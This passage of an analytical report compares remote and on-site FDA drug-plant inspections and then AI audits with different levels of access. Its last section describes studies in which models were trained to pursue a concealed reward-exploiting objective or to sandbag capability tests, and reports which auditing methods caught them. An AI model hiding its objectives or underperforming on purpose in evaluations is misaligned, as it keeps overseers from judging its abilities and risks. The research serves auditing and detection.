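The FDA also became somewhat more lenient. After an inspection, the investigator recommends an outcome and the FDA's drug centre makes the final decision. In most years the centre changed no more than 2.5 per cent of recommendations for voluntary action to no action, but it changed 12.2 per cent in 2020, 10.0 per cent in 2021 and 7.3 per cent in 2022. The FDA had said in March 2020 that it would take account of protocol deviations that the pandemic made unavoidable. The effect on the overall figures was small, since these percentages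 amount to about 14 inspections in three years.

Official action indicated, the most serious outcome, was too rare to show a trend. Only nine of the 2,836 inspections ended that way, because most such outcomes follow for-cause inspections, which the analysis also left out.

Most of the FDA's remote assessments of trials were of foreign sites that its inspectors could not reach. The FDA did not give these assessments the classifications it gives inspections, so even its own staff had no matching outcomes to compare.

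## The fall in data-integrity findings in 2021

The best-known evidence that remote review of drug factories misses things is a count of FDA warning letters, which Maan Abduldayem, an FDA consumer safety officer, presented at a conference in March 2022. According to RAPS's *Remote inspections prompt drop in data integrity citations in FY2021*, the FDA noted data integrity lapses in 32 letters in fiscal 2019, 24 in 2020 and five in 2021. It sent 99, 81 and 82 letters in total in those years, so it was still warning firms in 2021, but rarely about false or missing records.

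Abduldayem said the fall "highlights the importance of physical inspection of sites". The FDA may have found fewer lapses because it visited fewer plants, or because remote reviewers passed plants that had false records. Either explanation would support Abduldayem's point, but only the second would mean that remote review had failed.

### Where the letters came from

The FDA also broke the letters down by the evidence behind them. *FDA official* (Eglovitch, 2021) reported the 2019 figure from a talk by Francis Godwin, then head of the FDA's Office of Manufacturing Quality. The counts for 2020 and 2021 are calculated from Abduldayem's percentages.

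| Fiscal year | Inspections | Product samples | Records requests | Refused records requests | All letters | Letters with data integrity lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 32 |
| 2020 | 79 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 81 | 24 |
| 2021 | 22 | 48 | 10 | 2 | 82 | 5 |

FDA officials gave different letter totals for 2021, but the differences are too small to matter here. Godwin counted 80 that October, and a colleague counted 83 a year later, 21 of them from inspections.

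The total held up in 2021 only because of the letters based on samples, most of which went to makers of hand sanitizer. Without them, the FDA sent 99 letters in 2019, 79 in 2020 and 34 in 2021. Barbara Unger, a consultant whose figures RAPS reported, counted 106 letters in 2020 and 42 in 2021. Her 2021 figure is probably lower because she used a rule similar to that of Redica, a company that sells regulatory data, whose analysis left out most sanitizer letters.

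### What a product sample can reveal

In a product test, an FDA laboratory analyses the drug itself, often a sample taken at the border, so the result does not depend on whether the manufacturer's own test records are honest. This made sampling valuable when inspectors could not visit. Crowell's *GAO Calls on FDA to Prepare to Resume Inspections of Drug Manufacturers* reports that the FDA put 54 foreign plants on import alert because of sample results between March and the start of December 2020. By Godwin's figures, samples accounted for 1.8 per cent of import alerts in fiscal 2019 and 44.2 per cent in fiscal 2021, while the share from inspections fell from 54.4 to 4.7 per cent.

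Testing a sanitizer can reveal methanol, but it can't show whether the batch record is honest, invented or missing. Oyster and colleagues found that nearly 70 per cent of the letters based on samples cited a dangerous or undeclared ingredient in place of the proper one, and almost a third cited too little of the active ingredient. The FDA then argued that a plant that shipped such a product could not have working quality controls. That inference is reasonable, but it gives no information about the plant's records. The 48 sample-based letters in 2021, well over half of the total, were therefore almost certain not to cite a data integrity lapse.

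FDA laboratories also find only the contaminants they look for. In fiscal 2018, the agency began testing for nitrosamines, a group of impurities linked to cancer, after they were found in valsartan, losartan and similar heart drugs.

The failure rate among drug samples is a poor guide to the quality of drugs in general. The FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* (2022) covers 3,861 samples over five years. The share that failed rose from 7 per cent in fiscal 2017 to 16 per cent in 2020 and 35 per cent in 2021. The FDA attributes the last increase to its focus on sanitizers, drugs at risk of nitrosamine contamination and products related to COVID-19. The same kind of selection affects the figures on inspections.

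### Fewer visits, or visits that found less

In fiscal 2020, at most 24 of the 79 letters based on inspections (30 per cent) had data integrity lapses. If all five lapses in 2021 came from the 22 letters based on inspections, that year's rate was 23 per cent. At the 2020 rate, those 22 letters would have included about seven lapses. On these figures, the drop in letters based on inspections accounts for about 17 of the fall of 19, and the lower rate for about two.

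Even the lower rate may be due to chance. If three in ten such letters normally have a data integrity lapse, a group of 22 will include five or fewer with a lapse about 30 per cent of the time. The number of letters with data integrity lapses also fell roughly in line with the number of inspections, by 84 per cent compared with 78 per cent between fiscal 2019 and 2021.

Warning letters also lag behind the visits that lead to them. Oyster and colleagues found that all 71 inspection-based letters from March to December 2020 came from visits made before the pause, so fiscal 2020 looks almost normal in the table even though inspections had largely stopped halfway through it. The effect of the pause appeared only in 2021, when the FDA had few recent visits to write letters about.

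Oyster and colleagues also provide a rough independent check on the FDA's figures. They counted 107 inspection-based letters between March 2020 and February 2022, and about 17 per cent of them, or about 18, cited data integrity. The 107 include 34 letters to compounders, which mix medicines to order and which the FDA's series leaves out. If none of the 18 went to compounders, the rate among ordinary manufacturers was about 25 per cent, between the FDA's figures for 2020 and 2021.

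The FDA was visiting different plants in 2021, which weakens the comparison in a way that calculation can't correct. In fiscal 2021, 84 per cent of its inspections were in the United States, compared with 42 per cent in 2019. Letters to Indian firms fell from 16 in fiscal 2020 to two in fiscal 2021. A higher share of visits also followed a specific concern, which should have raised the rate of serious findings. The 23 per cent rate could therefore hide either a real fall or a real rise in what inspectors caught.

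### Which letters had the lapses

The calculation assumes that all five lapses came from visits. The FDA did not name the five firms, but at least three letters from fiscal 2021 described data integrity problems, and all three followed inspections. The FDA sent one of them, *BBC Group Limited* (2021), to a Chinese maker of sanitizer. When the inspector asked for data from one laboratory instrument, staff said that all test data from 2018 to 2020 were lost, according to the trade summary *FDA Warning Letter on Significant Data Integrity Issues at Chinese Manufacturer*. Global Key Solutions' *FDA WARNING_LETTER* summarises a letter to Adamson, a Californian testing laboratory that had run instruments for nearly three years with their audit trails switched off. In the third letter, the FDA criticised Toyobo, in Japan, for a too limited investigation of data integrity breaches, according to Global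 Key Solutions.

If records requests had produced the other two, the rate for visits would be three in 22, or 14 per cent. A rate that low would occur by chance only about 6 per cent of the time, so it would be harder to dismiss the possibility that inspectors were finding less per visit. Fewer visits would still explain most of the fall.

Counting letters by source can also hide what remote work contributed. BBC Group's inconsistent records prompted the visit, but its letter counts as the result of an inspection.

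If all five lapses came from visits, none of the ten letters based on records requests cited one. At the rate for inspections, about three would have, and the chance of none would be about 3 per cent. This is some evidence that reviewers who have only documents find fewer data integrity problems. But most of these letters went to makers of over-the-counter products, and many cited missing tests. A firm that never ran a test has no real result to falsify, though it could invent one.

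### The plants that passed

A plant whose false records satisfied a remote reviewer would not have received a warning letter for them, so the 2021 count of five data integrity lapses would not include it. In fiscal 2021 the FDA used records requests for 288 surveillance assessments of plants it could not otherwise have assessed, and these led to 21 import alerts. If 15 of the other 267 plants had invented their test results without the reviewers noticing, the count would be the same.

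In 2019 the FDA sent one warning letter citing a data integrity lapse for about every 52 inspections. If inspectors had visited the 288 plants and found lapses at the same rate, the FDA would have sent five or six more such letters. This is only a rough estimate of what reviewers may have missed, since the 288 plants may have been better or worse than those the FDA visited in 2019. It also counts only lapses serious enough for a warning letter.

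The series is much better evidence of what the FDA loses when visits stop. Inspectors who reached plants in 2021 found much the same types of fault as before, but fewer of them, according to Pink Sheet's *Fewer Observations, Shift In Emphasis Seen In FDA's Pandemic-Reduced Inspections*. The FDA sent 77 fewer inspection-based letters in 2021 than in 2019. At the 2019 rate, about 25 of those would have cited data integrity lapses.

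FDA researchers compared 5,609 inspections with 1,220 recalls from fiscal 2017 to 2021. Firms made more recalls of moderate seriousness in the year after a surveillance inspection than at other times, whatever the inspection's outcome. The FDA concluded that many of the defects could have gone undetected without inspections. The timing is consistent with that conclusion, but the agency also visits riskier plants first, and those plants probably have more recalls anyway.

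Inspections soon became the main source of warning letters again. *Most drug GMP warning letters in FY2022 stemmed from onsite inspections* (Eglovitch, 2022) reports that Jeffrey Meng, an FDA division director, said 42 of the 62 letters in fiscal 2022 followed inspections. He said alternative tools let the agency see only "a fraction of the firm's operations". Counting how many of the 42 letters cited data integrity lapses would be a good test of the arithmetic. If inspections were finding lapses as often as in 2020, about 13 of the letters should have cited one.

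### The rise in serious outcomes

The share of inspections classified as "official action indicated" rose from 13 to 30 per cent over the same two years, which seems to point the other way. The GAO's explanation was the higher proportion of for-cause visits, and its figures support this.

The number of serious outcomes fell by about half, from about 217 (13 per cent of 1,671 inspections) to about 110 (30 per cent of 365), while the FDA made less than a quarter as many visits. If it had chosen plants as it did in 2019, 365 visits would have produced about 47 serious outcomes.

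In fiscal 2021 the FDA made more for-cause inspections than surveillance inspections. Redica counted 115 surveillance inspections that year, under a third of the GAO's total. By fiscal 2023 surveillance inspections were again the most common type, and the rate of serious outcomes was back near its old level. If factories in general had deteriorated during the pause, the rate should have stayed high when routine inspections resumed.

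The return to the old rate is not conclusive, because the FDA had still not been back to many plants and the figures don't cover them. A better comparison would follow one type of inspection over time, but the GAO does not give outcomes by type. If for-cause inspections had the same rate in 2019 and 2021, the change in the mix of inspections would explain the whole rise.

### The Health Affairs study

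The most detailed academic work on the pause is *FDA Global Drug Inspections* (Cuddy, Lu and Ridley, 2023), published in *Health Affairs*. Cuddy and her colleagues used records of FDA drug inspections from 2012 to 2022, which they obtained through freedom of information requests, according to The Michigan Star. Myshko (2023), in *FDA Site Inspections Decreased During Pandemic*, explains that the team grouped the inspections by month and region and counted the days inspectors spent on them. The researchers measured quality by the share of inspections classified as "official action indicated" and did not test any drugs.

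The FDA's foreign inspections rose from 648 in 2012 to 954 in 2019, while its domestic inspections fell from 1,392 to 738. In 2022 foreign inspections were still 79 per cent below their 2019 level and domestic inspections 35 per cent below, though drug manufacturing and imports did not fall by as much. The agency's overall budget and staffing stayed steady, but inspectors spent longer on each visit, seven to 15 days by 2022, up from five to eight before the pandemic.

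Eglovitch (2023), in *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says*, reports that in 2019, 14 per cent of domestic inspections and 9 per cent of foreign ones ended in official action indicated, and that both rates had doubled by 2021. The shift towards American plants cannot explain the increase, because the rate rose in both groups. Cuddy and her colleagues point to the FDA's choice of sites. Plants inspected during the pandemic were nearly twice as likely to have a history of objectionable conditions as plants that were not inspected. Myshko reports that about 70 per cent of the inspections were return visits to plants with earlier deficiencies. Longer visits may also have helped inspectors find more problems.

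The FDA gave every plant advance notice during this period, which could have let dishonest firms hide faults. Cuddy and her colleagues correctly argue that this can't account for the rise, since hiding faults would have lowered the rate. But the rise does not show that notice is harmless, because inspectors might have found still more faults if they had arrived unannounced.

Cuddy and her colleagues base their warning about drug quality on a different finding, that plants comply less well as the time since their last inspection grows. They write that the delays "could have exposed US consumers to lower-quality products". The FDA's choice of sites probably did not create this association, because the agency visits riskier plants sooner, which would tend to weaken it. The association could still reflect other differences between plants, such as their location, and it concerns compliance rather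 than the medicines themselves.

The study's counts also differ from the GAO's, which show foreign inspections down 72 per cent and domestic inspections down 30 per cent between fiscal 2019 and 2022. The study used calendar years, which should have made its fall in foreign inspections smaller, because foreign visits were recovering in late 2022. Its data may therefore have missed some inspections. Myshko reports that the FDA made no inspections in China between April 2020 and March 2021, yet the agency began inspecting BBC Group on 22 March 2021. One visit hardly affects the overall results, but small gaps could affect the monthly figures for a single country.

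Cuddy and her colleagues counted inspections, so their study does not test whether remote reviewers miss faults that inspectors would find. They recommend hiring more inspectors, prioritizing foreign plants, relying more on other countries' regulators and using third parties more to check drug quality. In *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, Ridley also called for more testing of finished drugs. He overstated the problem by saying that the FDA does not test them, since it had collected and tested hundreds of samples a year.

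The FDA Group's *New Study Finds FDA's Inspection Pause May Have Compromised Drug Quality* reports that the FDA responded by saying more inspections were coming. The agency carried out more than twice as many foreign inspections in fiscal 2023 as in fiscal 2022. But in September 2024, an Associated Press analysis published by Fortune (2024) found that it had not returned to about 2,000 plants for a surveillance inspection since before the pandemic. Those plants were 42 per cent of the registered plants it had previously inspected.

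## What inspectors found once they were back on site

The FDA inspected two Indian plants three months apart, and its documents describe the findings in enough detail to judge whether records or video could have revealed each fault. Counts of warning letters can't show this for a particular plant. The judgment is easier in hindsight, because a remote reviewer at the time would not have known what to ask for.

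### The eye-drop plant

Global Pharma Healthcare, in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, made the eye drops behind the outbreak of drug-resistant infections that the FDA began investigating in December 2022. US shops sold them without a prescription under the EzriCare and Delsam Pharma brands. According to the FDA's warning letter, *Global Pharma Healthcare Private Limited* (2023), the outbreak affected more than 80 patients, of whom four died and at least 14 lost vision. Bacteria from three batches of unopened bottles closely matched samples from the patients.

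Eyes On Eyecare (2023) reported that the FDA had never inspected the plant before the outbreak. The law did not require it to, and the GAO notes that makers of some over-the-counter drugs can start selling in the United States before any inspection. The FDA contacted the plant shortly before the investigation began, but about something else.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | The plant makes its last batches of artificial tears for the United States |
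| 15 November 2022 | The FDA sends a records request about diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol |
| December 2022 | The FDA joins the investigation of the outbreak |
| 3 January 2023 | The FDA puts the firm on import alert because of its reply to the request |
| 30 January 2023 | The FDA recommends a recall of the drops |
| 2 February 2023 | The firm recalls the drops |
| 20 February to 2 March 2023 | The FDA inspects the plant for the first time |
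| 24 February 2023 | The firm recalls an eye ointment |
| 20 October 2023 | The FDA sends the warning letter |

The records request concerned the two poisons that had contaminated cough medicines in other countries. Global Pharma had told the FDA that it made a paracetamol syrup and some creams for the American market, and these products contain ingredients at high risk of such contamination. Its reply to the request showed that it did not control the risk properly.

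Within seven weeks of the request, a few exchanges of documents had given the FDA grounds to detain the firm's products at the border, without sending anyone to India. That was a month before the recall. Inspectors later found the same carelessness with other materials, which supported the reviewers' broader judgment of the plant. The firm had accepted two lots of the active ingredient in its eye drops on the supplier's word, without testing what they were, and had not adequately tested caps and plugs that a vendor supplied as sterile.

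The import alert probably prevented few infections, though. It did not apply to bottles already in American shops and homes. The plant had made its last batches for the United States seven months before the FDA asked for records, and nobody had asked the firm how it kept its eye drops sterile.

### Whether a better question would have been enough

If the FDA had sent Global Pharma a records request about sterility in 2021, it might have found many of the faults that inspectors found in 2023, because many of them were missing studies and tests, which reviewers can detect from documents.

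| What the FDA found | Could documents have shown it? | Could live video have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| No study showing that the sterilising step worked | Yes, because the firm had no study to send | Not needed |
| Bottles for repeated use with no preservative, and no test of whether they needed one | Yes | Not needed |
| A filling machine running outside its design limits | Yes, if the reviewer compared the settings with the specification | Unlikely |
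| No records that the firm had sterilised parts touching the product | Yes | Not needed |
| Workers with bare skin around their eyes during sterile work | Unlikely, since the firm had no written gowning procedure | Yes, in a demonstration |
| Stained and worn cleanroom clothing | No | Probably, if the camera came close |
| Greasy residue on the filling machine after cleaning | No | Only if the firm filmed that surface closely |
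| Bacteria in unopened bottles | No | No |

The faults most likely to have caused the contamination are mainly in the upper half of the table. The FDA had neither visited the plant nor asked about sterility. An honest reply to a well-chosen request would have given it ample reason to act, so the case is weaker evidence against remote review than it first appears.

This assumes an honest reply, and some of the firm's paperwork was unreliable. Staff used pre-filled batch release documents. A release document is supposed to record that a responsible person checked the batch and found it fit for sale, so a remote reviewer might have taken these forms as evidence of a check that did not happen.

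Global Pharma's answers in person were also unreliable. Staff first told inspectors that nobody cleaned or sterilised certain bowls on the filling line, then withdrew the statement but could not support the new version. A live video interview might have produced the same contradiction, but an exchange of emails probably would not have, because the firm could have agreed on one answer before replying.

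The firm's own test results would have reassured a reviewer. After the outbreak, it sent samples from its production areas to an outside laboratory, which did not find the bacterium. It also reported that bottles from its stored batches had passed testing. The FDA rejected both results. The firm had collected the production-area samples in January 2023, many months after making the last batches. Testing a sample of bottles can also miss contamination, because bacteria do not spread evenly through a batch. If one bottle in 100 were contaminated, a test of 20 bottles would miss the problem about four times out of five. FDA laboratories tested unopened bottles from American stock and found 18 batches that were not sterile. These tests were the strongest evidence against the product, and the FDA could have done them without an inspection or a remote assessment.

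Inspectors saw defects at the plant that would not appear in any record. Fierce Pharma's *After bacterial outbreak and 3 deaths, FDA flags production woes* lists protruding nails and cracked sealant in the filling room among the inspectors' 11 observations. Such defects matter because workers must keep the room free of microbes, and cracks are hard to disinfect. A video tour could show a cracked seal only if the person with the camera filmed it.

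Inspectors also visited another Indian maker of eye drops, Kilitch Healthcare, in October 2023. The following month the firm announced a recall of 27 products sold by chains including CVS and Walmart, citing "potential safety concerns after FDA investigators found insanitary conditions", according to HMP Global Learning Network. Global Pharma, by contrast, had recalled its drops before any inspector saw the plant.

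### Torn records at Intas

Intas Pharmaceuticals makes generic drugs at a large plant in Sanand, near the Indian city of Ahmedabad. Three FDA investigators inspected it from 22 November to 2 December 2022. On the first day, they found a truck about 150 metres from the plant, waiting for clearance to leave the industrial zone. According to the FDA's list of observations, the truck held clear bags of shredded paper and black bags of documents torn up by hand. The driver and the firm's employees confirmed that the bags came from the plant.

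Intas staff helped the inspectors piece some of the torn paper back together. The scraps included weighing slips and test printouts for drugs sold in the United States. Inspectors found more torn records in about 14 bags in a scrap room and in another bag hidden under a staircase.

The bag under the stairs smelled strongly of acid. A manager said that an employee had spilled some and wiped it up with tissues. Six days later, a laboratory employee said that he had torn up his printouts, thrown them in the bin and poured acid over them to hide a test that had gone badly. He had just heard that the inspectors were walking through the laboratory towards the room with the balances. A colleague had reported him the afternoon he did it, but his managers did not start an investigation until the inspectors raised the matter.

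Press reports of shredded and acid-soaked records are therefore accurate. Fierce Pharma's *Intas analyst poured acid over manufacturing docs, FDA says* reports that the FDA had rebuked Intas for this before, but that earlier rebuke was the list of observations from the same inspection, so both rebukes concern one incident. The evidence is clearest for the papers torn by hand, because inspectors and staff identified those as original test records.

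Remote reviewers could hardly have found any of this. They would have had to know about a truck outside the plant. Read-only access to the laboratory's computers would not have helped, because the torn slips held results that existed only on paper. In its warning letter, *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2023), FDA notes that one type of instrument could store its results electronically but that the firm did not use this function. Another type had no audit trail.

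One analyst had weighed samples of the same batches of an antidepressant several times and told inspectors that he had not reported all the results. The times on the torn slips did not match the laboratory's electronic log, and a remote reviewer would have seen only the log.

### Bacterial counts and other records

Laboratory staff at Intas used culture plates to check for microbes in the rooms where the company filled sterile injections. One analyst counted the colonies on each plate and a second checked the count. FDA inspectors looked at some of the plates shortly after the staff had read them, and in eight examples they saw more colonies than the official count. One plate with an official count of zero came from the cleanest grade of area, where the sterile product is exposed.

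From January 2020 until the inspection nearly three years later, Intas had recorded no result above its action limit in any such area. Those records would have looked excellent to a remote reviewer because they were complete, consistent and checked by a second person. The laboratory had also been counting two merged colonies as one, which broke its own written procedure. In one case, its identification instrument showed that the two colonies were different species. Photographs could have revealed the undercounts, but only if a reviewer had asked for pictures of all the plates before staff threw them away.

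Inspectors also found torn "unofficial" notes about alarms from the system that monitors air pressure, humidity and temperature. The notes mentioned low pressure and high humidity. In the official system, staff had marked all the alarms as non-critical and attributed most of them to cleaning, and an audit trail can't show that an entry was misleading from the start.

Remote reviewers could easily have found other faults at the same plant by requesting its records. Intas had aborted hundreds of runs on its chromatography instruments since January 2020. It had logged five incidents of lost documents since August 2020 and taken corrective action after only one. A 2018 report listed weak access controls and missing audit trails on its manufacturing equipment, and the firm had no record of fixing them. These logs and reports would have given a reviewer good reason to send inspectors.

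Analysts had also adjusted how the software measured peaks on some chromatograms, so that the results came out lower. When inspectors had the data reprocessed consistently, the result for an impurity in one sample rose above its limit. British inspectors have analysed laboratories' raw files on their own software, so a remote team could have done the same here. It would have needed the original files, because the problem isn't visible in a printout of the final result.

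Intas had also left a failed batch out of a report on whether one of its manufacturing processes was reliable. A reviewer who received only that report would not have known to ask about the batch. Such an omission is harder to detect remotely than a false figure.

### What the earlier visits to Intas had achieved

The FDA had seen similar faults at Intas before, including at an inspection from 20 to 28 May 2019. The firm had proposed specific remedies, but inspectors found the same kind of faults three and a half years later, so detecting bad practice does not always end it. The long gap between the two visits may have made things worse, but the pandemic was not the cause, because the faults were already there in 2019.

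The FDA placed the plant on import alert on 1 June 2023, six months after the inspection, and told the firm in a letter the next day that all drugs made there could be refused at the border. It had acted against Global Pharma seven weeks after only asking for documents, so the severity of the faults did not determine how quickly it responded.

Supply may be part of the explanation. The Sanand plant made injectable cancer drugs, and the halt in its production after the inspection contributed to the 2023 American shortage of cisplatin, a common chemotherapy drug. In its warning letter, the FDA asked Intas to contact the agency's drug shortages staff before doing anything likely to disrupt supply. The FDA would have faced the same choice between acting on serious faults and protecting supply if it had learned of the faults by video.

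Two other Intas plants have since received warning letters. The FDA inspected one, also near Ahmedabad, in May 2023 (FDA, *Warning Letter*) and the other, in Dehradun, in September 2025 (FDA, *Warning Letter 320-26-57*, 2026). The firm may have had problems throughout its operations, and the FDA may also have looked harder at its other plants after Sanand.

### Plants examined both ways

The Intas case shows that inspectors can find problems that documents don't reveal, but nothing in the FDA's account of the case indicates that reviewers had assessed the plant remotely first. Global Pharma and BBC Group, the Chinese sanitizer maker, are better comparisons because the FDA reviewed their records and then sent inspectors. Both firms failed the records review and the inspection, and the inspections confirmed the FDA's suspicions and revealed further faults.

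These two cases don't show how often remote reviewers pass a bad plant, because the FDA had already flagged both plants. Plants that passed a remote assessment and were later inspected would be more informative, whether they passed or failed the inspection. The GAO's report names none, though such plants almost certainly exist, given how many records reviews the FDA carried out before routine inspections resumed.

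To estimate how reliable remote review was, a researcher could start with the plants whose records the FDA assessed for surveillance in fiscal 2021, since few of those assessments led to import alerts. A freedom of information request might produce the list of plants, and the researcher could then look up the results of later visits in the FDA's public inspection data. The FDA ranks plants by risk, so the first ones revisited would probably be worse than average. That would make remote review look less reliable than it was, but the estimate would still be more useful than having none.

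### Presence and surprise

The Intas inspectors were in the building and moved around it in ways that staff could not fully predict. The employee with the acid was reacting to their approach, whether or not the firm knew the date of the visit. Inspectors who arrive without notice have a second advantage, because the firm can't clean up in the preceding weeks. Different types of examination combine these separate advantages differently.

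| Type of examination | Are inspectors at the plant? | What warning does the firm get? |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced inspection | Yes | None, or very little |
| Announced inspection | Yes | Usually weeks |
| Live video assessment | No | Both sides agree on the date |
| Records request | No | The request may come as a surprise, but the firm has time to prepare its reply |

In March 2022, the FDA began a pilot of unannounced inspections in India and China to find out what difference surprise makes. RAPS's *Unannounced FDA inspections have started in India, not China* reports that COVID-19 restrictions kept the programme out of China at first. According to the GAO, a visit counts as unannounced if the firm gets 72 hours' notice or less, and some firms get less than an hour. Other firms get at least eight weeks' notice. The FDA plans about 250 unannounced and 250 announced visits, and will compare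 their cost, the inspectors' opinions and the faults they record.

By May 2024 the FDA had started 142 of the roughly 500 inspections.

| Country | Unannounced | Announced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 94 | 20 | 114 |
| China | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Total | 110 | 32 | 142 |

Travel restrictions, a new visa process and Chinese laws on espionage and national security slowed the work in China. The FDA also sends two investigators on each unannounced visit for their safety, although most inspectors used to travel alone. Each unannounced visit therefore needs about twice as many of the FDA's scarce staff. FDA officials expected the final evaluation to take several years.

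The planned number of visits is enough to detect a large effect. Suppose 20 per cent of unannounced visits found serious faults and giving notice cut that to 10 per cent. With 250 visits of each kind, the FDA would have a nearly nine in ten chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With the 110 and 32 visits it had started by May 2024, it would probably miss the difference.

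The FDA evaluated the first phase in India in April 2023, and the GAO reports practical lessons from it. Inspectors twice arrived to find another country's regulator already at the plant. One plant had gone out of business, and staff at another, which was on import alert, told inspectors it was not ready. A records request might have made the trip to the closed plant unnecessary, since the FDA uses such requests to remove plants from its list, but it would also have alerted the firm. The FDA's plan to collect records before some foreign inspections in fiscal 2025 covers only announced visits.

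In May 2025 the FDA said it would expand unannounced inspections abroad beyond the pilot. It argued that foreign firms often had weeks to prepare, and that it still found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home. That comparison is weak evidence about the effect of advance notice, since foreign and American plants differ in many other ways. It is also hard to reconcile with the study in *Health Affairs*, in which foreign drug inspections ended in the most serious outcome less often than domestic ones in 2019. The FDA's figure covers food and other products as well as drugs, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

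Surprise visits have since become the norm for the FDA's offices in both countries. *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, a 2026 article by FDA officials Miller and Zeta, gives the shares of visits that were unannounced.

| FDA office | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026, part-year |
|---|---|---|
| India | 47% of 139 inspections unannounced | 87% of 76 |
| China | 19% of 192 | 61% of 114 |

Miller and Zeta call unannounced visits a more effective way to assess quality, but they do not compare what announced and unannounced visits found. The change of policy may also make that comparison harder. If the FDA gives notice to only one plant in eight in India, it probably has a special reason each time, such as a production line that runs only occasionally, so the plants given notice would no longer be comparable to the rest.

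In the European industry's survey for 2025, announced and unannounced inspections had similar outcomes. This is weak evidence that notice makes no difference, because the large companies surveyed may have little to hide. At a plant like Sanand, where a truck was about to take away two days' worth of torn records, even a day's notice could have changed what inspectors found.

Neither the pilot nor the survey measures what inspectors gain by being on site, because both compare one set of on-site inspections with another. If the FDA finds that advance notice makes little difference, that would remove one objection to remote assessments, which firms nearly always have time to prepare for, but remote reviewers would still not see the culture plates or the contents of the bins.

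## Audits of AI models with and without access beyond the API

The drug cases rarely show what remote reviewers missed, because hardly anyone examined the same plant both remotely and in person. AI researchers can avoid this problem by training models to have particular faults and giving them to auditors who do not know what the faults are. By giving some auditors more access than others, they can measure what share of the faults auditors find with each kind of access.

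### What each kind of access allows

An examiner with API-only access can send a model any input and study the output. This resembles testing samples of a finished drug without visiting the factory, except that the examiner can ask a model the same question thousands of times. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes this access as the minimum for any audit. Such access provides evidence about the actual system, whatever its internal design. The paper also treats the results as faithful to how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the model responds to auditors as it does to everyone else.

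The examiner cannot see the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its outputs. The examiner also cannot see the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes for each input.

| What the examiner gets | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Standard tests and attempts to provoke bad answers |
| Probabilities of each possible next word | A finer comparison between two models, or between two answers |
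| Weights and activations | A search for internal signs of a fault, and more efficient searches for inputs that cause failures |
| Permission to fine-tune, meaning to train the model a little further | A check on whether the model has abilities that it does not show |
| Training data | The examples that may have taught the model a fault |
| Code, documents and the developer's own test results | A view of how the developer built the model, and clues about what to test |

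*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls access to a model's inputs and outputs alone "black-box" and full access to the model "white-box". "Grey-box" access gives limited information about the internals, such as probabilities, and "outside-the-box" access covers data and documents. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses these terms differently. Its grey-box investigator has the logs and prompts of a system in use but not the model's internals. Its typical black-box investigator is an outside regulator called in after an incident, who needs the developer's cooperation to see anything more.

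Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need more than queries. A model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so queries can reveal a failure but cannot show that there are none. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. With access to the weights, auditors can mount stronger attacks, look for internal signs of a problem and fine-tune the model. With the training data and documents, they can choose better tests and trace a fault to its cause. The security risk need not be large, because a developer could build an API that lets outsiders run white-box tests without copying the weights.

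The paper drew on technical studies of individual methods and did not compare auditors with different access to the same model. Several later experiments have made that comparison.

### A hidden objective and four teams

The best-known of these experiments is by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. The language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Marks and colleagues trained a model on documents describing such errors, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also began exploiting errors described only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired the general objective of getting high scores. They also trained it to conceal this objective.

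Four teams then examined the model without knowing its objective or how it had acquired it, and three found the objective. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the team that failed was limited to the API, while a team with the weights and training data succeeded.

The successful teams searched the training data and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can label. They also used prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, which requires no access to the model's internals.

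The result fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but a single API-only team is weak evidence. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API-only team. Even if API-only teams succeeded in half of such audits, this one would have had a 50% chance of failing. The teams may also have differed in skill.

The game also does not show separately how useful the weights and the training data were. The data contained the documents used to plant the objective, so an auditor who searched it could find the cause directly. A fault that arose by accident might leave no such obvious trace.

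### Models that underperform on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, worked with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic to run a game with a harder task. Regulators and developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs. A model would undermine those decisions if it deliberately scored below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a "red team" prepared five models, code-named Cedar, Oak, Baobab, Maple and Yew. Cedar underperformed on many tests and Oak on one, a set of computer security exercises. The other three were harmless.

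A "blue team" of three or four people had to pick out the sandbagging models from a set that also included harmless ones. This is a stricter test than the hidden-objective game, because an auditor who suspects every model will fail it.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It put the likelihood of sandbagging above 90 per cent for all three harmless models and reported that only Cedar was fit to deploy. In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and could train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but it changed its correct verdict on Oak to a wrong one and finished with two out of five. Tossing a coin for each model would give at most one correct answer about one time in five, so the first score is not clearly worse than guessing.

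The blue team had the models' weights throughout and studied their activations, so the first phase was not a pure test of API-only access. The results for each method are therefore more useful than the scores.

| Method | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading test transcripts | Queries | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar; raised many false alarms about harmless models |
| Prompts meant to raise scores | Queries | Helped to flag Oak, but raised some harmless models' scores more than Cedar's |
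| Prompts meant to draw out an admission | Queries | No useful admissions |
| Probes, which are small classifiers trained to spot signs of deception | Activations | Clear signal on Cedar, false alarms on Baobab, no help with Oak |
| Training on one correct answer to the same task | Fine-tuning | Restored Cedar's full ability, and Oak's in later analysis; raised some harmless models' scores too |
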